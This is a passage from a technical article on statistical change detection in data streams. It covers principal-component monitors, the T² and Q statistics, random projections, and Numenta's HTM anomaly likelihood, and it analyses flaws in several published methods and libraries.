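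Kats's documentation cites Hirsch and Slack, but Kats calls a function from the pyMannKendall package that adds the variances as if the features were independent. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, this would raise the false-positive rate of a 5% test to about 15%. pyMannKendall has a separate function for correlated features.

Jacquelin Dietz and Timothy Killeen published a test in 1981 that keeps opposite trends from cancelling. It treats the S values as a vector and measures the vector's length relative to the covariance matrix of those values, much as Crosier's method does with sums. The operator can also apply Mann–Kendall to combinations of features, such as the difference between tokens and words, and principal components are a systematic way to find such combinations.

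### The principal-component procedure

The analyst fits the components once, on the reference data, and then applies them to each new input:

1. Standardise every feature with its mean and standard deviation in the reference data.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C of the standardised features, which is also their correlation matrix.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions v that satisfy Cv = λv. Each one is a list of weights, one per feature, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the reference data in that direction. Order them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
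4. Freeze the means, standard deviations, eigenvectors and eigenvalues.
5. Standardise each new input x with the frozen values and project it onto each eigenvector. The result, y = vᵀx, is the input's score on that component. Dividing it by √λ gives a score with a standard deviation of 1 on normal data.
6. Run a test, such as CUSUM, on the scores, and combine the results.

Refitting the components on each new window instead of freezing them would make the new scores uncorrelated by construction, even if the features' correlations had changed. A refit can also reverse an eigenvector's sign, which is arbitrary, and make the scores appear to jump.

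*Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (Tveten, 2019) gives the eigenvalues for two standardised features with correlation ρ as 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. When ρ is positive, the first component is the sum of the features divided by √2, and the second is their difference divided by √2. With a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so the first component holds 1.9/2, or 95%, of the total variance.

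The shift of (0.5, −0.5) in the chatbot example leaves the sum unchanged but moves the second component by 1/√2, or 0.71, which is 2.24 times that component's standard deviation of √0.1. The table compares the effects of this and other changes on the two components with their effects on tests of the separate features.

| Change | Separate features | First component (sum) | Second component (difference) |
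|---|---|---|---|
| One mean rises by 0.5, the other falls by 0.5 | 0.5 standard deviations each | No change | 2.24 standard deviations |
| Both means rise by 0.5 | 0.5 standard deviations each | 0.51 standard deviations | No change |
| Only one mean rises by 0.5 | 0.5 standard deviations in one | 0.26 standard deviations | 1.12 standard deviations |
| One standard deviation doubles | Variance × 4 in one | Variance × 2.3 | Variance × 7 |
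| Both standard deviations double | Variance × 4 in each | Variance × 4 | Variance × 4 |
| Correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | No change | Variance × 0.8 | Variance × 5 |

The sum never does much better than the separate features. Even when both means rise together, it shifts by 0.51 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for each feature, because two strongly correlated features contain little more information than one. Most of the benefit of PCA in this example comes from the component that explains 5% of the variance.

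### Combining the scores

One option is to test each component separately and raise an alarm when any test exceeds its threshold, with the thresholds adjusted for the number of components. If the readings are autocorrelated, the operator can set these thresholds by block resampling, keeping each reading's features together to preserve their correlations.

The traditional alternative divides the components into a group to keep, usually those with the largest variance, and a group to discard. It then calculates one statistic for each group:

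T² = Σ yⱼ²/λⱼ over the kept components

Q = Σ yⱼ² over the discarded components

Hotelling's T² measures how unusual a reading is within the normal patterns of variation. Q, also called the squared reconstruction error or squared prediction error, is the squared distance between the reading and the closest point that the kept components can reproduce. It therefore rises when the features no longer follow their normal relations.

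If the chatbot's operator keeps only the first component, the shift doesn't affect T², but it raises the average of Q from 0.1 to 0.6. If the limit on Q gives a false alarm on 0.27% of normal readings, as in Shewhart's rule, each reading after the shift has a 22% chance of exceeding it. The average wait is then between four and five readings, compared with 155 for Shewhart's rule on a single feature. Both T² and Q use only the latest reading, so for smaller shifts the operator would apply CUSUM to them or to the scores.

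The discarded components with the largest variances contribute most to Q, because Q sums the squared scores without dividing each by its variance. Suppose two discarded components have variances of 0.5 and 0.01. A shift of 0.3 in the second component is three of its standard deviations, but it adds only 0.09 to Q on average, and Q has a standard deviation of about 0.7.

If T² includes every component, it equals the squared Mahalanobis distance of the reading from the reference mean. *Koopman-theoretic Approach for Identification of Exogenous Anomalies in Nonstationary Time-series Data* (Mallen, Keller and Kutz, 2022) uses a version of this distance to find unusual nitrogen dioxide levels across groups of air-quality stations. Summing over components can hide a change in one of them. With 50 components, T² has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 on normal data, so a shift of 2.24 standard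 deviations in one component is hard to see because it raises the mean by only 5. The largest standardised score is better for detecting such a shift, while T² is better for detecting small changes spread over many components.

### A method that monitors the leading components

*A PCA-Based Change Detection Framework for Multidimensional Data Streams* (Qahtan, Harbi and colleagues, 2015) uses PCA to make whole distributions easier to compare. Estimating the joint distribution of many features takes far more data than estimating the distribution of one component at a time. The monitor therefore compares a test window with a reference window component by component, then applies the Page–Hinkley test to the resulting change scores.

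Menelaus contains an open-source version of the principal-component monitor. It fits the components on the reference window and keeps the leading ones that together explain 99% of the variance. For each kept component, it estimates the density of the scores in the reference and test windows and calculates a distance between the two estimates. The largest distance is the change score, so every kept component counts equally, however little variance it explains. After an alarm, the test window becomes the new reference window, and the monitor refits the components.

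Menelaus's default settings make the detector slow. With a window of 1,000 readings, it computes a change score every 50 readings and raises an alarm only when the cumulative total exceeds 10. Under the default distance measure, a score cannot exceed 0.83, and the Page–Hinkley test subtracts at least 0.1 from each score. An alarm therefore takes at least 14 scores, or about 700 readings, however large the change.

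The code for the default distance in Menelaus also has a flaw. It evaluates each window's density at that window's own readings, then compares the two lists of densities item by item. Adding a constant to every reading in a window does not change its list, so once new readings fill the test window, a pure shift in the mean has no effect on the expected distance. The library's histogram option avoids this problem by using the same bins for both windows.

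Tran, Fan and Shahabi (2019) say that the Page–Hinkley settings in the method of Qahtan and colleagues are difficult to choose in practice. Their own detector keeps 99.9% of the variance and also takes the largest distance over the components. It then uses either the average of a run of recent distances or the longest rising sequence among them, so a brief spike is less likely to cause an alarm.

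A rule of keeping 99% of the variance would keep both the sum and the difference in the chatbot example, because the sum holds only 95%. If the correlation were 0.99, the sum would hold 99.5% and the rule would discard the difference. The difference would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the shift of (0.5, −0.5) would move it by 7.1 standard deviations. The rule therefore drops a component when its features are almost redundant, which is when that component is most sensitive to a departure from their usual relationship.

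### The case for minor components

Kuncheva and Faithfull (2014), in *PCA Feature Extraction for Change Detection in Multidimensional Unlabeled Data*, argue for monitoring the components with the least variance to detect changes unrelated to the structure of the data, such as when a sensor starts to produce random noise. They prove that if the mean of two normally distributed components is equally likely to shift in any direction, the lower-variance component is more often the more sensitive one. By their formula, the higher-variance component would be more sensitive to only 14% of such shifts in the chatbot example.

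Kuncheva and Faithfull tested whether discarding the leading principal components makes changes easier to detect. They used 35 datasets, windows of 50 readings and two artificial faults. One fault shuffled the values of randomly chosen features within the test window, and the other swapped whole features with one another. The detection score measured how far the readings in one window lay from clusters fitted to the other window. They compared the scores of changed and unchanged windows, first with the raw features and then with the remaining components.

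Discarding the components that held the first 90% or 95% of the variance gave significantly better detection than using the raw features. Keeping every component gave significantly worse detection, possibly because the rotation made the clusters fit less well. Scores from the minor components also tracked a classifier's accuracy more closely than raw-feature scores did, in 26 of the 35 datasets when values were shuffled and in 32 when features were swapped.

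Both faults break the relations between features, which gives minor components an advantage. Shuffling a feature's values within a window does not change that feature's distribution, so only a change in its relation to other features can reveal the fault. The experiment also compared raw scores without setting a threshold, so it gives no false-alarm rate or detection delay.

Tveten notes that Kuncheva and Faithfull's theory describes changes in the components, not in the original features. For example, one of their proofs adds the same amount to the standard deviation of both components, which changes the smaller one by a larger proportion. Tveten starts from changes in two correlated features and compares the components by Hellinger distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far apart two distributions are. The minor component is more sensitive if one mean changes, if one variance increases,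 or if the correlation changes, unless the correlation both reverses sign and becomes stronger.

The leading component is more sensitive if both means move equally in the direction of the normal correlation. It is also more sensitive if one variance decreases, unless the correlation is above about 0.87 and the decrease is large enough. At a correlation of 0.9, for example, the minor component becomes more sensitive only when one feature's standard deviation falls by more than half. The two components are equally sensitive if both variances change by the same factor.

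Tveten simulated a thousand random correlation matrices for 20 and 100 features, with a thousand sets of changes each. The minor components were the most sensitive on average, whether the mean, the variance or the correlation changed. The results varied widely around that average, so the best component depends on the system's correlations and on the change.

An operator who can describe the likely changes can choose components by their sensitivity to those changes, instead of taking only the most variable or only the least variable. Tveten and Glad (2019), in *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections*, do this for changes in the mean or covariance that affect only some of the features. Their procedure almost always selects some of the least variable components.

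### Why minor components can mislead

These theoretical comparisons assume that the analyst knows the correlation matrix. In practice, the smallest eigenvalues tend to be underestimated, because PCA selects directions in which the reference data happen to vary little. If 20 features are independent with a variance of 1, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the smallest eigenvalue estimated from 100 reference readings will be about 0.3. New readings still have a variance of 1 in that direction, so nearly one in ten will fall outside limits set at three estimated standard deviations. With 1,000 reference readings, the figure is still about 1%, compared with the intended 0.27%.

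This problem also affects T², Healy's CUSUM and Crosier's version, because all of them divide by small variances. The operator can reduce it by fitting the components on one part of the reference data and estimating the variance of their scores on another. Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue also prevents the smallest from dominating, but makes the monitor less sensitive to real changes in the low-variance directions.

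Mallen and colleagues keep only enough leading components to explain at least 90% of the variance, and discard those with the smallest variance as mostly noise. Their main test case was the fall in nitrogen dioxide during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which affected many stations at once and in the same direction, so it probably appeared in the leading components. Their choice suits shared changes of this kind, but in the chatbot example it would discard the only component that shifts.

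Testing each principal component separately can miss a change, even if the operator keeps all the components. Suppose the variance of one feature in the chatbot example rises from 1 to 1.4 and that of the other falls to 0.6, while their covariance stays at 0.9. The sum and the difference keep their variances of 1.9 and 0.1, so if the data are normal, each score has the same distribution as before, but the correlation between the scores rises from 0 to 0.92. Separate tests on the components would miss this change, whereas tests on the original features would detect it. *Linear-time Detection of Non-linear Changes in Massively High Dimensional Time Series* (2015) criticises PCA-based detectors for assuming that components are independent both before and after a change.

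### Several normal states and refitting

Many systems have more than one normal pattern of correlations. Bette, Schreckenberg and Guhr extended Tveten's simulations to systems that alternate among several normal states in *Sensitivity of Principal Components to System Changes in the Presence of Non-Stationarity* (2023). They compared a monitor that knows the current state with one that uses the average of all the states. For the second monitor, they counted as detectable only the part of a change that exceeded the largest difference between any normal state and the average.

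Knowing the state improved detection on every component, and the minor components benefited most when correlations changed. In simulations with 20 features and seven related states that differed in their correlations, the monitor using the average could not detect further correlation changes on any component. With three states, it could detect some of these changes on the minor components.

Bette and colleagues also tried the method on traffic counts from 35 detectors on the motorway around Cologne. They calculated a correlation matrix for each hour of the normal working days and used these matrices to divide the day into five periods. They then tested whether the method could detect a Sunday and the start of a summer holiday period. When they required a period's average distance from normal to exceed its usual maximum, the version without separate periods detected neither change on any component,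 while the version with separate periods could detect both on suitable components. Each comparison used a single randomly chosen normal day as its benchmark, so the example illustrates the method but does not measure its error rates. Bette and colleagues caution that the advantage of minor components holds only on average over many systems, so one example cannot confirm it.

If the normal state changes permanently, the operator has to refit the components. Moving-window PCA refits them on recent data at regular intervals, and recursive PCA updates them as readings arrive. Both can adapt to a slow drift before the monitor detects it. An operator who also keeps the original components can check how far the stream has moved in total.

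Refitting only after an alarm avoids some of this risk. Tran and colleagues tested this approach on the task of finding individual outliers in 11 data streams with changing distributions. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of reported outliers that are real with the share of real outliers that the detector reports. A PCA model that they never refitted scored between 0.19 and 0.87, and one that updated continuously scored between 0.62 and 0.89. Refitting every 5,000 readings gave scores of 0.87 to 0.92. Refitting after each change found by the rising-sequence rule did slightly better, with scores of 0.90 to 0.95.

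The timing of the refit also matters. When a detector reacts quickly, the current window still holds many readings from before the change. Menelaus uses that window as its new reference, so its new components may describe a mixture of the two distributions. Tran and colleagues wait until the window contains only readings from after the estimated change point. As with any restart after an alarm, a person should check that a fault did not cause the new distribution before refitting.

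### Nonlinear structure and neural embeddings

PCA finds only linear relations between features. Engineers often encode the time of day as the sine and cosine of an angle, so that 23:59 and 00:01 have similar values. Every valid pair then lies on a circle. If requests arrive evenly through the day, the two features have equal variances and no correlation, and PCA finds no minor component. A bug that sets both features to zero puts the inputs at the centre of the circle, where no valid input can be. T² is zero there, which indicates no deviation from normal.

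Adding the squares of both features to the data solves this problem. The squared sine and squared cosine always add to 1, so PCA on the enlarged set finds a component with no variance, and the faulty inputs deviate along it. Kernel PCA generalises this by comparing inputs with a similarity function, which has the same effect as applying PCA to a very large set of nonlinear features. Another option is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs each input. Its reconstruction error can be used in the same way as Q, although a flexible network may reconstruct abnormal inputs well too.

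For text and images, the features are often a neural network's embeddings. An embedding of 768 numbers has 295,296 variances and covariances to estimate. With fewer than 769 reference inputs, at least one component has no variance in the reference data, and computing T² on all the components would require dividing by zero. The operator can keep fewer components or collect more reference data. Averaging embeddings over batches, as Ackerman and colleagues did, makes shifts in the mean easier to detect, because an average of 16 independent inputs has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single input. But averaging also makes it harder to detect a fault that affects only one input in each batch.

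Updating the network that computes embeddings changes their coordinates, so monitoring requires a new baseline even if the inputs have not changed. Individual embedding coordinates rarely have a clear meaning, so a component's weights are little help in finding the cause of an alarm. Reading the inputs with the most extreme scores on that component is usually more informative.

### Random projections and other recent methods

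Some newer methods replace principal components with randomly chosen directions. *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits a sliding window in half, projects both halves onto many random directions and measures how far apart the projected readings are in each direction. The average over all directions is the sliced Wasserstein distance. Calculating it only requires sorting the projected readings, which takes much less computation than comparing the full distributions. The method also uses the projections to identify which features contributed most to a detected change.

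To set the threshold, Jacob and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to the distances from the separate projections and smooth its parameters over recent steps. In theory, the gamma approximation holds for shifts in the mean when there are many features. They caution that the threshold does not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate, partly because successive windows overlap. On average, their method raised at least 48% fewer false alarms than widely used alternatives, with comparable or better detection.

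Although described as a CUSUM-style monitor, the procedure accumulates less evidence than Page's method. At each step, it adds the new distance to a running total and raises an alarm if the total exceeds its previous value plus a limit. The previous total cancels from both sides of this comparison, so an alarm depends only on whether the latest distance exceeds the limit. The rule is therefore closer to Shewhart's, applied to a statistic that already summarises a window of readings. Because the limit adapts to recent distances, a slow drift could raise the limit along with the distances.

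Random projections also ignore the normal correlations between features unless the operator allows for them. In the chatbot example, shifts of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) produce the same squared sliced Wasserstein distance, 0.25, although the second is more than four times as large relative to the normal variation. Dividing the principal-component scores by their standard deviations before projecting them would restore this difference but also bring back the problem of estimating small variances. Jacob and colleagues treat random projections as a compromise between computation and statistical power, and cite earlier work showing that they do not always improve drift detection.

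Other methods test directly for changes in covariance. Jacob and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Deng and others that measures distances between correlation matrices and feeds them into a CUSUM. A monitor can also find the direction in which the variance of recent readings has grown most. If the operator first divides the reference components by their standard deviations, normal data have a variance of 1 in every direction, so the leading component of the recent data is the direction with the largest proportional increase in variance. When the correlation in the chatbot example falls from 0.9 to 0.5, this direction is the difference between tokens and words, whose variance has grown fivefold. As with a learned likelihood ratio, the monitor should run its CUSUM only on readings that it did not use to find the direction.

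## Anomaly likelihood from forecast errors

Anomaly likelihood tests how well a forecaster predicts the readings, whereas CUSUM and Mann–Kendall test the readings themselves or combinations of them. A weekly cycle that would set off CUSUM every Monday causes no alarm once the forecaster has learned it, but an ordinary value at the wrong time of day counts as a surprise. Ahmad and Purdy, at the software company Numenta, proposed the method in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (2016). Despite its name, anomaly likelihood is unrelated to the likelihood ratio that CUSUM accumulates.

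### From forecast to alarm

At each step, a forecaster predicts the next input from earlier ones. The anomaly score s measures how much the prediction differs from the actual input, from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a completely wrong one.

Ahmad and Purdy's forecaster is Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), a sequence-learning algorithm that keeps learning as data arrive. HTM codes each input as a long list of zeros with a few ones, and its prediction is a similar list. If a(xₜ) is the code of the latest input and π(xₜ₋₁) is the prediction made one step earlier, the score is

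sₜ = 1 − π(xₜ₋₁)·a(xₜ)/|a(xₜ)|

The score is the fraction of ones in the input's code that the prediction missed. If the code has 40 ones and the prediction included 30 of them, the score is 0.25. When HTM predicts that either of two inputs could come next, its prediction contains the ones of both, so the score is 0 whichever arrives.

The rest of the method works with any forecaster that produces a score. For an ordinary forecaster, the score can be the size of the forecast error. The Python library PySAD has a class that applies the later steps to any detector's scores. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (Islam and Miranskyy, 2026) applies the same steps to four kinds of neural network.

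*A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) sets a limit on individual errors in one of its detection rules, which flags those more than three standard deviations from their training mean. But some streams are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. Ahmad and Purdy give the example of a website's load balancer, whose response times occasionally jump at random. Each jump produces a high score, so a limit on single scores would raise many false alarms. The real fault in their example was that the jumps became more frequent.

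They therefore compare recent scores with a longer history of scores. Let μₜ and σₜ be the mean and standard deviation of the last W scores, and let μ̃ₜ be the mean of the last W′ scores, where W′ is much smaller than W. The anomaly likelihood is

Lₜ = 1 − Q((μ̃ₜ − μₜ)/σₜ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The monitor raises an alarm when Lₜ ≥ 1 − ε. Ahmad and Purdy use W = 8,000, W′ = 10 and ε = 10⁻⁵. If readings arrive every five minutes, this compares the last 50 minutes with the last four weeks.

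Suppose the long-run mean score is 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the mean of the last ten scores rises to 0.40. The difference is 0.30, or 2.5 standard deviations. Q(2.5) is 0.006, so L is about 0.994, which is below the 0.99999 threshold, so the monitor raises no alarm. An alarm requires a difference of 4.26 standard deviations, or a short-run mean of about 0.61. If normal scores are close to 0.10, six of the last ten inputs would have to be complete misses.

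### What the forecaster hides

Anomaly likelihood can detect only changes that make the forecasts worse, so the choice of forecaster matters. The eight readings used earlier show this, although they are too few for a realistic history. Suppose the forecaster always predicts the reference mean of zero, and the score is the absolute error without an upper limit. On independent, normally distributed data, such scores have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. The eight scores average 1.09, which gives an L of 0.68. If the forecaster instead predicts that each reading will equal the one before, its seven errors average 0.90, less than the 1.13 expected on such data, and L is 0.39. The readings drift upward, but each is close enough to the last that the errors stay small. CUSUM raised an alarm on the same readings because it added up how far they were above zero, whereas an absolute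 error discards the direction.

D'Ottavio, Dyer and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory tried Numenta's HTM software on data from a particle accelerator's control system. In *Experience Using NuPIC to Detect Anomalies in Controls Data*, they report that it worked well on outliers and changes of level, but barely responded when they doubled the frequency of a sine wave with 360 readings per cycle. It did better with 60 readings per cycle.

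They do not explain the difference, but it probably comes from how the inputs are encoded. By default, the software divides the range of values into 130 buckets. At 360 readings per cycle, the wave moves by at most about one bucket per reading, and doubling the frequency raises this only to about two. A prediction that the next value will be close to the last one is nearly right in both cases. At 60 readings per cycle, doubling the frequency raises the largest step from about 7 buckets to 14. Sampling more often can therefore make a change harder for a one-step forecaster to detect.

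### Why the likelihood is not a probability

In an ideal version of L, a value of 0.9999 would mean that 99.99% of normal periods had lower recent scores than the current one. A Numenta forum user, wip_user, in *Clarification on anomaly score and anomalylikelihood*, took it to mean that the system was 99.99% confident of an anomaly, but the chance that an alarm is real also depends on how common anomalies are.

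The published formula does not give that share either, because it measures a ten-score average against the larger spread of single scores. If the scores are independent, the standard deviation of a ten-score average is 0.12/√10, or 0.038, so the short-run mean of 0.40 in the example is 7.9 standard errors above normal. The formula divides by 0.12 instead and gives 2.5. That denominator would be right only if the ten scores in the short window were always equal.

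Numenta's code differs from the formula on this point. *Anomaly Likelihood Scorer*, an R version of the code, calculates the mean and standard deviation from past ten-score averages instead of single scores. This also accounts for autocorrelation, which makes averages vary more. The table applies both approaches to the same example.

| Spread used in the calculation | Standard deviation | Distance of 0.40 from the long-run mean | Short-run mean needed for an alarm |
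|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores, as in the formula | 0.12 | 2.5 standard deviations | 0.61 |
| Ten-score averages, independent scores | 0.038 | 7.9 standard deviations | 0.26 |
| Ten-score averages, AR(1) scores with φ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 4.9 standard deviations | 0.36 |

Correcting the scale makes the monitor much more sensitive, but it does not make L a probability, because the scores are not normally distributed. They lie between 0 and 1, and on a predictable stream most are near 0 with a few much higher. Suppose a forecaster completely misses a random 1% of inputs and predicts the rest perfectly. The published formula then raises an alarm only after five misses in ten readings, which happens by chance in about two of every 100 million windows. The corrected formula needs only two misses, which happens in 0.43% of windows, over 400 times the intended rate. Its ARL is about 1,260 readings,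 or just over four days of five-minute data.

The same calculation may explain one of Ahmad and Purdy's examples, in which their monitor raised an alarm at two consecutive spikes in the trading volume of Facebook shares but not at single spikes. If a spike counts as a complete miss and one reading in a hundred is a spike, two consecutive spikes would give an L of only 0.97 under the published formula but would raise an alarm under the corrected version.

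Ahmad and Purdy write that ε = 10⁻⁵ should give about one false positive in 10,000 records, although read literally as a probability it would give one in 100,000. Neither figure is an average run length (ARL), because successive short windows share nine of their ten scores, so false alarms come in runs. Ahmad and Purdy acknowledge that the normal distribution is not always correct and suggest trying others.

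The choice of distribution matters because the history is too short to show how often such extreme values occur. Eight thousand scores contain only 800 separate averages of ten, so the operator has to extrapolate to a probability of one in 100,000. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail than the normal, about one error in 200 would exceed a limit set for that probability using a normal distribution. *Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (2026) uses exponential tails because they give a simple rule that is stable in operation. It averages the errors from forecasting and from reconstructing each reading, fits an exponential distribution for each feature of each piece of network equipment, and sets the threshold at a high quantile. A more flexible gamma distribution brought little practical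 benefit.

In practice, operators tune ε. Riganelli, Saltarel and colleagues (2021), in *Cloud Failure Prediction with Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, used likelihood thresholds between 0.8 and 0.95 on 150 measurements from a cloud telephone system. At such low thresholds, anomalies are common even in normal operation, so they trained a second model to recognise the usual pattern of anomalies and raised an alarm only when the pattern changed. Their best setting, with a threshold of 0.9, detected 92% of failures, and 65% of its predictions were correct.

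D'Ottavio and colleagues instead require ten consecutive likelihoods above 0.999. A single bad score can meet this requirement, because it stays in the short window for ten readings. The R version sets a minimum of 0.03 for the long-run mean and about 0.017 for the standard deviation. With those minimums, one complete miss in an otherwise perfectly predicted stream gives an L of 0.99997 ten times in a row.

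The R version also has an error that prevents an alarm set at 0.99999 from ever going off. After calculating L, the code should report only the first of a run of values above 0.99999 and lower the rest to 0.999, so that one incident does not produce a string of alarms. It should do this by comparing each value with the previous one, but it compares each value with itself and so lowers every new value above the threshold.

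### When predictions suddenly improve

Ahmad and Purdy's formula responds only to an increase in errors, although they say that a stream that goes from "wildly random to completely predictable" will also trigger an alarm. If the long-run mean score is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the last ten scores are all zero, the short-run mean is 2.5 standard deviations below the long-run mean and L is only 0.006.

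The released code does respond to improvements, because it treats a short-run mean below the long-run mean as if it were the same distance above. In this example L becomes 0.994, or almost exactly 1 with the corrected standard deviation, and the monitor raises an alarm. This treatment also keeps L from falling below 0.5. koichi (2018) pointed this out on Numenta's forum and suspected a mistake, but someone replied that Numenta had designed it that way.

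An alarm for improved predictions can catch faults that a monitor that detects only larger errors would miss. For example, if a data feed freezes and repeats its last value, the stream becomes perfectly predictable. But the alarm works only on streams that are normally hard to predict, because a score can't fall below zero. In the earlier example, with a long-run mean of 0.10, even ten perfect predictions bring the average score only 2.6 standard errors below normal, so L cannot exceed 0.996.

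### Combining several streams

Ahmad and Purdy suggest running a separate forecaster on each stream and multiplying the tail probabilities, the Q values in the formula for L. The combined likelihood is 1 minus the product, and the alarm threshold stays at 1 − ε. In their example of two measurements for Comcast shares, neither was unusual enough to raise an alarm by itself. One had a tail probability just above 10⁻⁵, and when the other's fell below 0.1, the product fell below ε.

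The product of several tail probabilities is not a tail probability, because it shrinks as streams are added. A stream whose recent scores are exactly average has a Q of 0.5. With 17 such streams, the product is 0.5¹⁷, or 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the alarm threshold of 10⁻⁵, so the monitor would raise an alarm although no stream showed anything unusual. If the streams are independent and each Q is accurate, the product falls below 10⁻⁵ about 92% of the time on normal data. Even with two streams, it does so 12.5 times as often as intended.

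The statistician R. A. Fisher solved this problem in the 1930s. If the probabilities are accurate and independent, −2 times the sum of their natural logarithms follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per stream, which gives the correct limit for any number of streams. For 17 streams and a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵, the product of the probabilities must fall below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Correlated streams need a different limit, which the operator can find by resampling reference data in blocks.

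*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) adjusts for the number of streams by multiplying the logarithm of ε by that number, which makes the threshold too strict. With 17 streams and ε = 10⁻⁵, the product would have to fall below 10⁻⁸⁵. The evaluation reduces this problem by trying values of ε from 0.1 to 10⁻⁵ and reporting the best result for each dataset, but an operator without labelled anomalies cannot choose ε that way.

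Faults often spread from one part of a system to another with a delay, so the unusual scores may not coincide. Ahmad and Purdy therefore smooth each stream's tail probabilities over time before multiplying them, giving the most weight to the latest reading. The weights follow half of a normal curve with a standard deviation of six readings. As written, the formula averages the probabilities, which makes it slow to respond. If the probabilities for two streams drop from 0.5 to almost zero at the same moment, the older values keep the product above 10⁻⁵ for roughly 17 readings. Smoothing the logarithms instead would let a very small probability have an immediate effect.

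There is little evidence on how well the combined rule works. In the forum thread *Anomaly detection in multiple data sreams*, a developer explains that Numenta ran only a quick set of experiments and never added the rule to its software. In *Combining multiple metrics into a likelihood*, a reply to the user efriis describes small spreadsheet tests on proprietary data.

### Adaptation and contaminated history

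Anomaly likelihood adapts to a lasting change in two ways. A forecaster that keeps learning, as HTM does, eventually predicts the new pattern, and its scores fall back to normal. Even if the forecaster never adapts, the high scores enter the long window, so the monitor compares later scores with a history that includes them.

The second kind of adaptation is fast. Suppose the mean score rises permanently from 0.10 to 0.40 and the monitor uses the corrected standard deviation of 0.038. The new scores raise the long-run mean slowly, but they widen the spread quickly because the history now contains two levels. After about 290 readings, or about a day at one reading every five minutes, a short-run mean of 0.40 no longer raises an alarm, even though less than 4% of the long window is new.

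A larger change does not keep the alarm on for much longer. If a fraction f of the scores in the window follow a very large step, the new level is √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations above the long-run mean, whatever the size of the step. This falls below the required 4.26 once f exceeds 5.2%, or 417 of the 8,000 scores. An operator who checks the monitor only on Monday could find no sign of a permanent failure that began on Friday evening, unless the system had recorded the alarm.

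High scores from an incident also make the monitor less sensitive after the incident ends. If 200 readings have a mean score of 0.90 and the stream then returns to normal, the short-run mean needed for an alarm rises from 0.26 to about 0.68. It stays there for four weeks, until those scores leave the window. During those weeks, the monitor would miss a second incident with a mean score of 0.40. A contributor to the forum discussion *Dynamically Updating the Anomaly Likelihood Window* describes the same problem, saying that a step in the data "poisons" the period of history that contains it.

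Operators can leave scores from a known incident out of the history. D'Ottavio and colleagues similarly suggest turning off the forecaster's learning while the data are known to be abnormal and turning it on again afterwards. Using the median and a measure of spread that ignores extreme values would also limit the effect of a short incident.

Freezing the history at the reference data prevents both problems, but every legitimate change keeps raising alarms. Islam and Miranskyy tested this choice by calibrating the likelihood only on training data, as an operator would before deployment. Their four datasets range from single measurements to IBM cloud records with over 100,000 features. They found that fixed thresholds failed when the data shifted, and that many very poor detection results came from unstable calibration rather than the detectors. In some recordings of simulated computing jobs,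 the test data drifted steadily away from the training data even outside the labelled anomalies.

*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* compared a scoring rule that used a fixed mean and standard deviation of the training errors with one that updated them over a moving window, using ten models and seven datasets. Moving windows worked better overall, with an average rank of 2.0 among four scoring rules, compared with 3.2 for fixed values. But they did worse on one set of spacecraft data, probably because the window adapted to the anomalies, which lasted about 1,000 readings on average, while the window held 2,000.

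Good benchmark results can come from parts of a detector other than the likelihood calculation. In the forum thread *Htm.core vs NuPIC on NAB*, a user raised an HTM detector's score on the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark from around 50 to 65 by adding a separate check for values outside the usual range.

### Ericsson's sequential test on HTM errors

*A Hybrid Framework for Real-Time Data Drift and Anomaly Identification* (Bandyopadhyay, Bose and Roy Chowdhury, 2025) replaces the comparison of two averages with Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The Ericsson researchers wanted a drift detector that would not need retraining after each change. HTM adapts to the new data, and they use the test to look for periods when HTM predicts poorly.

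The method does not use Lₜ. It takes the absolute difference between HTM's prediction and the reading, divides it by k times the standard deviation of recent readings, and caps the result at 1. If this score exceeds 0.65, the reading counts as 1, and otherwise as 0. The test then compares two hypotheses about how often ones occur. In the published experiments, the rate is 45% if nothing has changed and 50% if the data have drifted. With the chosen error rates of 5% for false alarms and 0.5% for missed drifts, the monitor reports a drift when the number of ones in t readings exceeds

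14.9 + 0.475t

and then starts again from zero. Even if every reading counts as 1, reaching this limit takes 29 readings.

These settings appear to guarantee false alarms. The experiments use k = 1, so a reading counts as 1 whenever the prediction is wrong by more than 0.65 standard deviations. On unchanged, normally distributed data, a forecaster that always predicts the true mean would be wrong by that much 52% of the time. That exceeds even the rate the test associates with drift, so the test would falsely report drift about once every 370 readings. A less accurate forecaster would cause more false alarms. The nominal 5% error rate does not apply here, because it requires that normal data produce ones at most 45% of the time.

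Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested the detector on simulated streams of single, normally distributed readings. The mean followed a repeating wave, changed smoothly along a random curve, or rose abruptly by 2 at the 250th reading. They judged the results from plots of the alarms and did not report an ARL or an average delay. They say the detector raised no alarm on a stream without drift, but only after they had increased the standard-deviation window from its initial 15 readings. The window size affected the results more than the two hypothesised rates did.

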